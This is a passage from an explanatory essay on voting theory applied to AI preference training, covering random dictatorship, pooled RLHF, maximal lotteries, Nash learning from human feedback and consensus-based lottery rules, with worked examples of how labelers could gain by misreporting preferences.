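Drawing a person for each query is one of a family of rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues call *voting by issues*. These rules use a person's vector only to determine which answer that person would pick on each query. They then turn the votes on each query into a probability for each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and an answer that everyone votes for must be chosen with certainty.

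Theorem 2 states that every such rule is strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and the person affects each query only through their vote on it. An honest report therefore gives them the best vote on every query. Exaggerating has no effect, because the rule doesn't depend on how strongly anyone prefers an answer.

A majority vote on each query also belongs to this family. Suppose each query offers the electorate of 100 two of the three behaviours A, B and C, and each pair comes up equally often. Under majority voting, the model chooses B in two thirds of queries and A in the rest, as it would under the random pair rule. If a randomly drawn person decides each query instead, the model chooses A 38% of the time, B 45% and C 17%, as it would under proportional Borda.

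Gibbard's theorem leaves far fewer efficient rules that are strategyproof, but it applies when people can have any preferences over the outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that linear preferences are a narrower class, so more rules remain strategyproof.

### One set of parameters in place of a draw

Storing an add-on for every participant would be cumbersome and may be unnecessary. Suppose 70% of people want answer 1 to some query and 30% want answer 2. A random dictatorship gives answer 1 with 70% probability. A single model does the same if it scores answer 1 higher than answer 2 by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

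Theorem 3 extends this to all queries together. One fixed vector can give every person the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, except when people agree in certain ways. The vector matches the vote's overall impact but usually can't match the vote on each query, because a model faces far more kinds of query than it has features.

For example, suppose 70% of people want more of a single feature, and the two answers differ by one unit of it on half the queries and by three units on the other half. A random dictatorship picks the majority's preferred answer 70% of the time on both kinds of query. The single model with the same impact has a weight of about 0.35 on the feature, and it picks the majority's answer on 59% of the one-unit queries and 74% of the three-unit queries. The minority therefore gets its preferred answer more often on the one-unit queries and less often on the three-unit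 queries. Because the three-unit queries matter three times as much, these changes cancel out and everyone's expected welfare stays the same.

The exception arises because the Bradley–Terry formula never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Ann and Ben both want detail every time, so a model that reproduced their coin toss exactly would need an infinite weight on detail. However, a weight of 6.9 is enough to give the detailed answer 99.9% of the time. The possible impacts in this example form a square with corners at (±0.25, ±0.25). A single model can reach any point inside the square but can only approach its edges, and the target (0, 0.25) lies on an edge.

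In general, a developer cannot exactly reach the target when everyone always wants more of some feature or weighted combination of features. The developer can still get as close as they like, so the exception matters little in practice.

### Pooled RLHF as a randomly drawn labeler

Proposition 4 concerns the usual practice of pooling everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Suppose the developer fits one vector $\hat\theta$ to the pooled labels and deploys a model that gives answers with the fitted probabilities. If $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favour the first answer to query $z$, the best fit satisfies

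$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\,\mu_z\right].$$

The left side is the average amount of each feature in the model's choices. The right side is the average amount if the developer instead drew a labeler at random for each query and used that labeler's choice. Everyone's expected welfare is therefore the same under the model as under the random draw.

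In the electorate of 100, the best-fitting scores were slightly off for A's individual contests but matched its total. If queries are spread evenly across the pairs, the model therefore chooses A in 115 of every 300, exactly as often as randomly drawn labelers would.

Each labeler's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that query, so someone who supplies 5% of the labels has a 5% chance. Pooling the labels therefore gives people weights even if the developer never considered how to weight them.

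Corollary 1 covers the case where every labeler always picks the answer they prefer. Each label is then a vote that shows which answer the labeler prefers but not how strongly, so pooled RLHF becomes a form of voting by issues and is strategyproof. If each labeler's share of the labels is also the same on every query, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship.

### Why RLHF can still be manipulable

Proposition 4 is compatible with the earlier proofs that labelers can manipulate RLHF. Those proofs assume that the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, while Proposition 4 assumes that it gives each answer with the fitted probability, which changes what a labeler can achieve by lying.

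If the 40 people who like A best falsely rank B last, a model that always chooses the highest-scoring behaviour switches from B to A. If the model instead chooses between pairs with the fitted probabilities, the same labels and scores leave A at 38%, lower B from 45% to 32% and raise C, the behaviour these people like least, from 17% to 30%.

The same goes for the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed, in which one of eleven labelers cut total utility from 9.9 to 0.1 by exaggerating a feature that nobody values. If the model followed a randomly drawn labeler, it would follow this person one time in eleven whatever they claimed, and total utility would average about 9.

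When labels are noisy, labelers can also manipulate the result by exaggerating their preferences, even if the model gives its answers with the fitted probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest labeler who likes one answer better by 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. If they answer as if the gap were 1.5, they pick it 82% of the time, and the model gives that answer more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in their Corollary 3 that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the labeler, and that a larger exaggeration benefits them more.

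Labelers can gain the most from this manipulation by always picking the answer they truly prefer. If everyone did so, the labels would show only which answer each labeler prefers, and Corollary 1 would apply. The manipulation therefore pushes pooled RLHF towards a random dictatorship. It also removes the information noisy labels contain about how strongly people hold their preferences, such as how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who need it.

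People's choices may already be fairly close to plain votes. In a kidney allocation dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, 23% of the comparisons were repeats, and participants answered 6.9% of these differently than before. The difference between pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive about their closest calls, but people are most likely to waver on those calls.

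### When users ask different questions

Proposition 4 also requires queries to appear in the same proportions in training as in use. Otherwise, labelers can again gain by lying about what they want.

Suppose ten people label two kinds of comparison, plain against humorous and short against detailed. Seven prefer humour and seven prefer detail, so the model gives humour and detail a weight of 0.85 each. But most user requests force a choice between a short, humorous answer and a plain, detailed one. The weights cancel, and the model gives each answer half the time. One labeler likes both humour and detail but cares more about humour. By pretending to dislike detail, they reduce the votes for it from seven to six, and the model then gives the short, humorous answer 61% of the time instead of 50%. If users had made the same separate comparisons as the labelers, the lie would only have given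 this person less of the detail they like.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not know the query distribution even approximately. An and Du cite a similar warning from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig against applying voting theorems to RLHF without checking that the theorems fit. Dai and Fleisig point out that the model changes during training and can be used in conditions different from those in which people gave feedback.

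### Fixed features and linear preferences

The proofs also treat the features as fixed. This is exactly true if the developer freezes the model's internal representation of text and trains only a final linear layer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the representation too, so the guarantees become approximate. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave measuring the size of this error to future work.

They did test whether people's preferences are linear in the features, using the same four datasets on which they compare the welfare effects of different rules. They compared the linear model with a quadratic one, in which the value of a feature can level off or accelerate. The quadratic model was better on both measures of fit only for kidney allocation, where it predicted 89.1% of new choices, compared with 87.8% for the linear model. On the Moral Machine data, the quadratic model did slightly worse than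 the linear model, which was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If preferences were in fact quadratic, a developer who maximised total welfare as if they were linear would lose between about 1% and 4% of it.

These results suggest that curved preferences are a small problem, at least in these datasets. The Moral Machine figure is more worrying, because a model that predicts a person's choices so poorly doesn't represent them well if they are drawn.

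If people vote directly on every query, Theorem 2 doesn't need linear preferences, only that welfare adds up over queries. Theorem 3 does need linear preferences, because a single model offsets people's losses on some queries with gains on others. In the one-feature example, a minority member for whom the large queries matter five times as much as the small ones would do slightly worse under the single model than under a real draw.

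### More than two possible answers

Language models usually choose among many possible answers. In the electorate of 100, a model that chose among all three behaviours in proportion to their fitted strengths would do A 37% of the time, B 49% and C 14%. A random dictatorship would choose A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%.

Honest reporting is also no longer always a voter's best choice. If A's 40 supporters falsely rank B last, the model does A 40% of the time instead of 37%, while B falls to 31% and C rises to 29%. Most of A's supporters would be worse off, but those who like B only slightly more than C would gain.

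*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to fix this. Suppose half the labelers rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, and a random dictatorship would never choose B because nobody ranks it first. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison still splits 50–50, but a random dictatorship would choose B half the time. No method that uses only the pooled comparisons can tell these two populations apart.

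Asking people for their first choices is impractical when the options are all the texts a model might write, so Kim and colleagues work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the comparisons. In the electorate of 100, at most 40 people can rank A first, because only 40 prefer it to B. Their method then builds a model that keeps roughly to the possible shares. People can still sometimes gain by misreporting, so the method isn't strategyproof, but it limits how far any group can raise its favourite's probability this way. The limit depends on the group's size.

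### Training that removes the lottery

Developers who train a language model to score highly on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started from. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the reward model scores it $r(y)$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

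*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this matches the reward model's shares only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model doesn't already favor an answer. The table applies the formula to a query on which 70% of people want answer 1.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Starting model gives answer 1 | Trained model gives answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
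| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 37% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 99.98% |
| No penalty | 50% | 100% |

The 30% almost disappear if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty lets the lottery be distorted by the starting model's leanings, which nobody voted for. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often strongly favoured one answer in a pair. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, has a related weakness, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), because its implied scores are unreliable for answers that the starting model rarely gives.

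Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory this reproduces the reward model's shares exactly, but it made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, probably because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and the new term gave them some weight. A version that applies the term only to plausible answers reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, so most of the mismatch remained.

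### Always giving the likeliest answer

Even a model with exactly the right probabilities stops being a lottery if the developer sets it to always give its most likely answer. Developers often want this setting because it makes a system's behaviour repeatable, and a carmaker would have good reason to choose it. If the model's probabilities match the sizes of two groups, 70% and 30%, the minority then wins none of the disputed cases instead of 30% of them.

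A minority of 49% would lose just as completely. Kim and colleagues point out that when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny shift in opinion can flip the model's behaviour. If 49% want an answer and another 2% switch to it, a model that keeps the lottery gives that answer 51% of the time instead of 49%. A model that always gives its most likely answer goes from never giving it to always giving it, so people can gain a lot from a few false labels.

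A's supporters can still make the model choose A by falsely ranking B last, because a single vector fitted to pooled labels doesn't follow the majority on every query. If the most likely answer to each query were always the one that most people voted for, nobody could gain by lying, because majority voting on each query is strategyproof.

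## Maximal lotteries, which randomise only when majorities conflict

Random dictatorship leaves the result to chance whenever two people have different favourites, even if one option would win every head-to-head vote. A *maximal lottery* uses chance only when majorities conflict. In the electorate of 100 people, it always chooses B, because B beats both A and C. Germain Kreweras considered the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*).

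### A game played on majority margins

The definition uses a game for two players. Each secretly names an option. The first player wins the *majority margin* of their option over the other player's, which is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. The second player loses the same amount. If all 100 people rank honestly, the first player's winnings are:

| First player names | Second player names A | Second player names B | Second player names C |
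|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| C | −50 | −50 | 0 |

A player who always names B never loses. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every fixed choice loses to something, and the only safe strategy is to pick each move a third of the time. A maximal lottery is a safe strategy for the game on margins. If $M(x,y)$ is the margin of $x$ over $y$, it is a set of probabilities $p$ such that

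$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \;\ge\; 0$$

for every lottery $q$ that an opponent might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and there is exactly one if the number of voters is odd. As Brandl and colleagues point out, it picks a single option for certain exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

With only two options, a maximal lottery is a majority vote. A 30% minority therefore wins none of the disputed cases, whereas random dictatorship would give it 30% of them.

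Majority cycles seem to be uncommon in political elections. A summary of 37 empirical studies, cited by Brandl and colleagues, concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. They become more likely as the number of options grows. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50. A language model can give far more than 50 answers to most prompts, so its developer might encounter cycles more often than an election official.

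### Forty false rankings

The 40 people who like A best can create a cycle by falsely ranking C above B. B still beats A by 20, and A still beats C by 50, but C now beats B by 65 votes to 35, a margin of 30. When three options form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so here A gets 30%, B gets 50% and C gets 20%.

Suppose A's supporters value A at 1, B at $b$ and C at 0. If they report honestly, B wins for certain, which is worth $b$ to them. If they lie, A wins with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.2, which is worth $0.3 + 0.5b$. They gain by lying if $b$ is less than 0.6. Supporters who like B nearly as much as A do worse by lying, because they gain little when A replaces B and lose a lot when C does.

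None of these people could create the cycle alone. B's margin over C is 50 when everyone ranks honestly, and each false ranking reduces it by 2, so creating the cycle takes at least 26 false rankings.

| A's supporters who rank B last | A | B | C | They gain if B is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |
| 26 | 3% | 69% | 28% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 0.33 |
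| 35 | 22% | 56% | 22% | 0.50 |
| 40 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.60 |

A bloc barely large enough to create the cycle mostly helps C, the option its members like least, so they need to be confident that many others will join in.

Liars gain more from the same lie under other rules. A wins outright with 21 liars under a Borda count, and with 26 if plurality decides whenever there is no Condorcet winner. An and Du suggest that rules which choose the Condorcet winner are less manipulable than Borda-like averaging, and this holds for a maximal lottery in this electorate.

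C's supporters can also reverse the effect of the lie. If 16 of the 25 pretend that B is their favourite, B beats C again and is certain to win. This benefits any of them who value B at more than 0.4, on a scale where C is worth 1 and A is worth 0.

The lie depends on ranking B last, which nobody in this electorate honestly does. If the developer accepted only rankings that fit the scale from writing the speech to declining, A's supporters could still make C win, but they couldn't make A win. More generally, *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) reports that if the permitted rankings always produce a Condorcet winner, choosing that winner is strategyproof. As with the median, restricting the rankings works only if nobody truly holds an excluded one.

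### When a lie counts as a gain

Researchers have proposed weaker definitions of strategyproofness than Gibbard's, which count fewer lies as successful:

| Definition | A lie succeeds if | Do maximal lotteries prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (Gibbard's) | it raises expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits the ranking | No |
| Pairwise comparison | the new lottery is more likely to give the better outcome of the two than the worse one | No |
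| Weak | it raises expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the ranking | No |
| Pairwise comparison with a certain outcome | it succeeds by pairwise comparison, and one of the two lotteries is a certainty | Yes |

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) studies the pairwise comparison standard, which assumes that people want to minimise the chance of regretting their choice of lottery. By this standard, all 40 of A's supporters gain from their joint lie, no matter how much they like B, because it gives them a 30% chance of something better than B and a 20% chance of something worse. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) examines the weak definition, under which the joint lie doesn't count as a successful manipulation because supporters who value B at more than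 0.6 lose by it.

Maximal lotteries fail the first three of these definitions, even though all of them concern only one person acting alone. Suppose 39 of A's supporters are already lying. If the 40th joins them, A's chance of winning rises from 28.6% to 30%, while B's falls from 51.0% to 50% and C's from 20.4% to 20%. The 40th person gains whatever their utilities.

The effect can be much larger in a small group. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two people rank three options X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. The maximal lottery is X 60%, Y 20% and Z 20%. If one of the people who rank Y first reports Z, X, Y instead, the lottery becomes X 20%, Y 20% and Z 60%. That person's favourite, Y, is as likely as before, but 40 percentage points have moved from their last choice, X, to their second choice, Z. Brandt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone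 can gain in this sense in most electorates where majorities form a cycle.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the last definition in the table gives some protection, because one person acting alone can't replace that certain winner with a lottery that is more likely to give them something better than something worse. Brandl and colleagues say that nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery in such an electorate, but a person who cares about expected utility sometimes can. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, B, A. B wins for certain. If the first person reports A, C, B instead, each option gets a one-third chance. The result is as likely to be better than B as worse, so the person gains nothing by pairwise comparison. But their expected utility rises if they value B at less than half as much as A, with C worth nothing.

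### Restricting how strongly people feel

A developer might know something about how strong people's preferences are. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) asks whether honesty can be safe for people with particular utilities. He proves that if no single person with those utilities can ever gain by lying, a group who share the same true ranking and utilities can't gain by lying together. The 40-person bloc did gain by lying, so a single person with the same preferences could gain in some electorate.

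The safe range can be very narrow under the *Condorcet rule*, a simpler relative of the maximal lottery. This rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every option the same chance. With three options, people who value their second choice at less than halfway between their last and their first can gain by creating a cycle. Those who value it at more than halfway can gain by ending a cycle, because they prefer getting their second choice for certain to an even draw among all three. Honesty is always safe only for people who value it at exactly halfway, at least if no head-to-head vote ends in a tie.

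This exception disappears with four or more options. Lederer proves that a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner cannot guarantee that voters never gain by misreporting, even if everyone with a given ranking has the same known utilities, provided these depend only on each option's place in the ranking.

Rules based on first choices can do better if people care mainly about their favourite. One of Lederer's rules chooses an option for certain if more than half the people name it as their favourite. Otherwise it gives an equal chance to every option that somebody named. With three options, people gain nothing by misreporting if they value their second choice no more than halfway between their first and third. With more options, the second choice usually has to be worth even less. If people may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no Pareto efficient rule that prevents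 them from gaining by misreporting can guarantee an option a chance much greater than its share of first choices, which leaves the developer with something close to random dictatorship.

### Conflicts between efficiency and honesty

Comparing lotteries in a way that weakens strategyproofness can also make efficiency more demanding, so the two aren't necessarily easier to combine. Suppose three of five people rank X, Y, Z, one ranks Y, X, Z and one ranks Z, X, Y. Random dictatorship gives X 60%, Y 20% and Z 20%. By pairwise comparison, the first three people would rather have X for certain. The other two have no preference, since the lottery is as likely to give them something better than X as something worse. Random dictatorship is therefore inefficient by this standard, while a maximal lottery chooses X.

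Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more options, no rule that treats people alike and options alike is both efficient and strategyproof by pairwise comparison, except perhaps in some very small electorates. They also prove that no rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner is strategyproof by this standard if the number of voters is odd and at least five. Neither conflict arises with three options, because the Condorcet rule, adjusted for ties, then meets all the requirements.

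The weak definition permits more rules. Brandt and Lederer show that the Condorcet rule satisfies it with any number of options, but the rule is inefficient when there are more than three. If a fourth behaviour D, which everyone considers worse than C, joined a cycle of A, B and C, the rule would still choose D a quarter of the time.

Another family of rules nearly avoids this problem. The developer counts how many head-to-head votes each option wins, raises that number to a high power and gives each option a probability proportional to the result. With the fifth power, honest ballots in the electorate of 100 give B a 97% chance and A 3%. Raising the power brings the rule as close as the developer likes to always choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one, and never choosing an option that everyone considers worse than another. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof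 rule does both exactly.

A related theorem covers rules that use only majority margins. With five or more options, no such rule that treats all options alike can be both efficient and weakly strategyproof. This matters for AI training because pairwise comparisons measure majority margins more directly than they measure anything else, and maximal lotteries need no other information.

Strategyproofness under Gibbard's strong definition requires giving up much more. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that no strategyproof rule that treats people alike and options alike can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of more than $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of options. With three options, the limit is two thirds, which is B's chance under the random pair rule. With 100 candidate answers, it is 2%.

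### Training a language model towards a maximal lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, the London School of Economics and the University of Waterloo, argues that developers can already train models towards maximal lotteries with *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF). Munos and colleagues introduced NLHF in 2023. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that NLHF replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers the first. Unlike a single list of scores, a preference model can represent a cycle.

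The developer then trains the language model to do as well as possible against the opponent that beats it most often. If $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a labeler picks answer $a$ over $b$, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\,P(a \succ b)\,\pi'(b) ,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two models' probabilities of giving each answer. This is the game on majority margins in another form, since a margin of 20 in 100 people corresponds to a 60% chance of winning a comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that labelers who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random. Labelers would then prefer the model's answers to those of any other model at least half the time, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes.

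In practice, NLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty ensures a unique solution, but that solution generally isn't the maximal lottery. As in ordinary RLHF, the starting model's leanings then affect the result.

The "Nash" in the name refers to an equilibrium between the two language models. Labelers aren't players in this game, but their answers determine its payoffs, so a labeler who lies changes the game. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that most analyses assume the preference game is fixed and known. The guarantees from these analyses cover how well training finds the equilibrium of the reported preferences, whether or not the reports are honest.

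### The colour experiments

*Jackpot!* tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, with a single prompt that asked for a favourite colour. It used small invented populations with known rankings of red, green and blue. For each test, it generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person at random and recording that person's true preference. It trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a relative of NLHF.

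| Population | Ordinary RLHF | Maximal-lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One colour every time (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first population, red wins the Borda count by 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five people like blue best. Removing green reverses the RLHF result even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

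These results match the theory, but they come from a very simple test in which the model had only three possible answers and all the labels were honest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* bases its case on respect for majorities, sensible handling of cycles and robustness to irrelevant options. It doesn't present resistance to misreporting as an advantage of the method.

In the first population, maximal lotteries do remove one incentive to lie. Under the Borda count, blue's three supporters can get their favourite only if at least two of them falsely rank red last. Under a maximal lottery, they get blue by answering honestly, and red's supporters can't prevent it, because a majority ranks blue first.

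### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly extended the method to more varied labelers. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a model against several opponents at once instead of one. They report better results than existing NLHF methods on instruction-following tests, including when labelers want different things. Doing better when labelers honestly disagree doesn't show that they have less to gain by lying.

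Developers can also use maximal lotteries to compare finished models, with each model as an option and users' votes as the comparisons. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting lotteries are highly sensitive to differences between people's preferences and can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. The lottery is similarly sensitive to false rankings in the electorate of 100, where B is certain to win with 24 liars but has a 69% chance with 26.

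Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst result over a range of plausible changes in the preference data. On large datasets, these gave more reliable win rates across different labelers. Because false labels also change the data, a robust lottery might limit the damage from a small bloc of dishonest labelers. It wouldn't necessarily make honesty each labeler's best choice, because the developer sets the range around the reported data, and people could still gain by changing that data.

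## Lotteries used as a fallback to encourage agreement

Random dictatorship ignores an option that nobody ranks first, even if it would suit everyone. Suppose 50 of 100 people like A best and the other 50 like B best. Everyone values their favourite at 1, a compromise, C, at 0.8, and the other group's favourite at 0. If everyone is honest, A and B each have a 50% chance, so each person's expected value is 0.5. If everyone names C instead, C is certain and each person gets 0.8. Random dictatorship is therefore not group-strategyproof, since all 100 people gain by misreporting together. The rule is still Pareto efficient in the earlier sense, because A and B are each somebody's favourite, but everyone prefers C to the lottery between them.

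An agreement to name C would be hard to keep. The table shows what A's supporters and B's supporters get, in that order.

| | B's supporters name C | B's supporters name B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters name C** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.9 |
| **A's supporters name A** | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each group gains 0.1 by going back to its favourite, whatever the other group does, and a single person who breaks the agreement gains 0.002. Strategyproofness therefore undermines the compromise, even though it also protects honest voters.

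### A consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot

Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, has worked with the mathematician Forest Simmons on rules that let people choose the compromise openly. In the simplest one, from *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010), each person fills in a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise the group uses random dictatorship, drawing one fall-back ballot at random to decide the winner.

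The fallback determines who gains by refusing to agree. Heitzig and Simmons give the example of a committee of ten in which six members favour A, the status quo, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. If the committee falls back on a majority vote or the status quo, the six can block C and get A. With a random ballot as the fallback, blocking C gives them only a 60% chance of A.

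Voters can safely fill in the fall-back ballot honestly, because it counts only in the random dictatorship that follows a failed consensus. Heitzig and Simmons also prove that when everyone prefers some option to the fall-back lottery, no group can gain by deviating from a unanimous vote for that option, even if its members coordinate through a mediator. In the 50–50 example, anyone who refuses to name C lowers their own expected utility from 0.8 to 0.5.

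Heitzig and Simmons concede that the rule has other equilibria, in which the compromise, C, is not chosen. If A's supporters write A on both ballots and B's supporters write B on both, no single person can create a consensus by switching to C. They rule out these outcomes by assuming that people can plan a change together, which is easier for a committee than for thousands of strangers.

Unanimity also gives everyone a veto. If one of the hundred people values C at only 0.4, that person will honestly prefer the lottery, and their refusal lowers everyone else's expected value from 0.8 to 0.5.

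The same paper describes a version for groups that haven't settled on one compromise. People also rate the options, and the option on a randomly drawn consensus ballot wins if everybody rates it at least as highly as the fall-back lottery. This gives people a reason to lie on the fall-back ballot. Suppose B's supporters value C at 0.55, A at 0.2 and an extreme option D at 0. If everyone votes honestly, the lottery between A and B is worth 0.6 to B's supporters, so they reject C. If A's supporters falsely name D as their favourite, the lottery is worth only 0.5 to B's supporters, so they accept C. Heitzig and Simmons acknowledge this weakness in a footnote but add that comparing a person's ballots could expose the lie.

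### The Nash lottery

The *Nash lottery* looks for the compromise itself, so nobody has to propose one. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, adapt it from research on dividing resources, with the chance of winning as the resource. Each person $i$ rates each option $x$ from 0 to 100. If $r_{ix}$ is that rating and $p_x$ is the option's probability, the rule picks the probabilities that maximise

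$$\sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_x r_{ix}\,p_x\Big) .$$

The inner sum is the person's expected rating of the result. Because of the logarithm, raising a low expected rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. If 70 people rate only A above zero and 30 rate only B above zero, the rule maximises $70\ln p + 30\ln(1-p)$, apart from a constant, where $p$ is A's probability of winning. The maximum is at $p = 0.7$. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only function here that gives every group power in proportion to its size.

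In the 50–50 example, honest ratings of 100, 80 and 0 make C certain. But A's supporters can do better by understating how much they like C:

| A's supporters rate C at | Result | Value to A's supporters | Value to B's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (honest) | C 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | A 17%, C 83% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 25 | A 33%, C 67% | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 0 | A 50%, B 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule is not strategyproof for individuals either. If just one of A's supporters rates C at zero, A gets a chance of about 2.6%, and that person gains about 0.005.

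If both groups rate C at 25, they get the lottery between A and B. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that there is a stable outcome in which each group rates the compromise at its own share of the electorate. Here both groups would rate C at 50, and C would tie with the lottery and win on the tie-break. If either group rated C any lower, C would lose. In this stable outcome both groups would be misreporting, but C would win just as it would if both were honest.

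The Nash lottery can also react strangely when a voter honestly changes a rating. Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, give an example with two voters. One rates A, B and C at 6, 0 and 2, and the other rates them at 0, 12 and 9. The lottery then picks A with probability 25% and C with probability 75%. If the first voter raises A's rating from 6 to 12, B's probability rises from zero to 50%, although B is the option this voter likes least.

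### Maximal partial consensus

Heitzig and colleagues designed *maximal partial consensus*, or MaxParC, partly to avoid this behaviour. Under MaxParC, raising one option's rating never raises another option's chance of winning. People again rate every option from 0 to 100, but a rating is now a conditional promise. A rating of 30 means "I approve this option if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it." A rating of 0 means the voter never approves the option, and 100 means the voter always does.

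The organiser counts an option's approvals by sorting its ratings from lowest to highest and finding the first one that is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. The voter who gave that rating and everyone after them approve the option. Suppose five people rate an option 0, 10, 50, 70 and 90. The rating of 0 fails because it is not above 0%. The rating of 10 fails because 20% of the ballots come before it. The rating of 50 succeeds because only 40% come before it, so three of the five people approve.

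Finally, the organiser draws one ballot at random. Of the options that this voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins, and total ratings break any ties.

Suppose everyone in the 50–50 example rates their favourite 100, the other group's favourite 0 and C 1. A rating of 1 means that each person will approve C only if all the others do. They all do, so C has 100 approvals against 50 each for A and B, and it wins whichever ballot the organiser draws. If one person changes C's rating to 0, the other 99 people no longer approve C either, and the result is the lottery between A and B, which leaves that person 0.3 worse off.

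The conditions are essential. Under an older rule, in which people either approve an option or don't, one person could withdraw approval from C and leave the other 99 approvals in place. That person's ballot would then go to A instead of C, for a gain of 0.002. The same thing happens under MaxParC if people use the ratings to show how much they like each option. If everyone rates C at 80, someone who lowers their rating to 0 gains the same amount, because the others still approve C. MaxParC therefore isn't strategyproof when people use the ratings this way. The best rating depends on how many others will cooperate, which voters have to guess.

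MaxParC can also find a compromise that only some people accept. Suppose 40 people favour A, 40 favour B and 20 favour D. A's and B's supporters value C at 0.8, while D's supporters care only about D. A rule that requires unanimity would fall back on the lottery, which gives A's and B's supporters an expected value of 0.4 each. Under MaxParC, those 80 people can rate C at 21. The 20 refusals don't break their condition, so C wins with probability 80% and D with probability 20%. This raises the expected value for A's and B's supporters to 0.64, and D's supporters keep their proportional chance.

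### What strategic voters can still do

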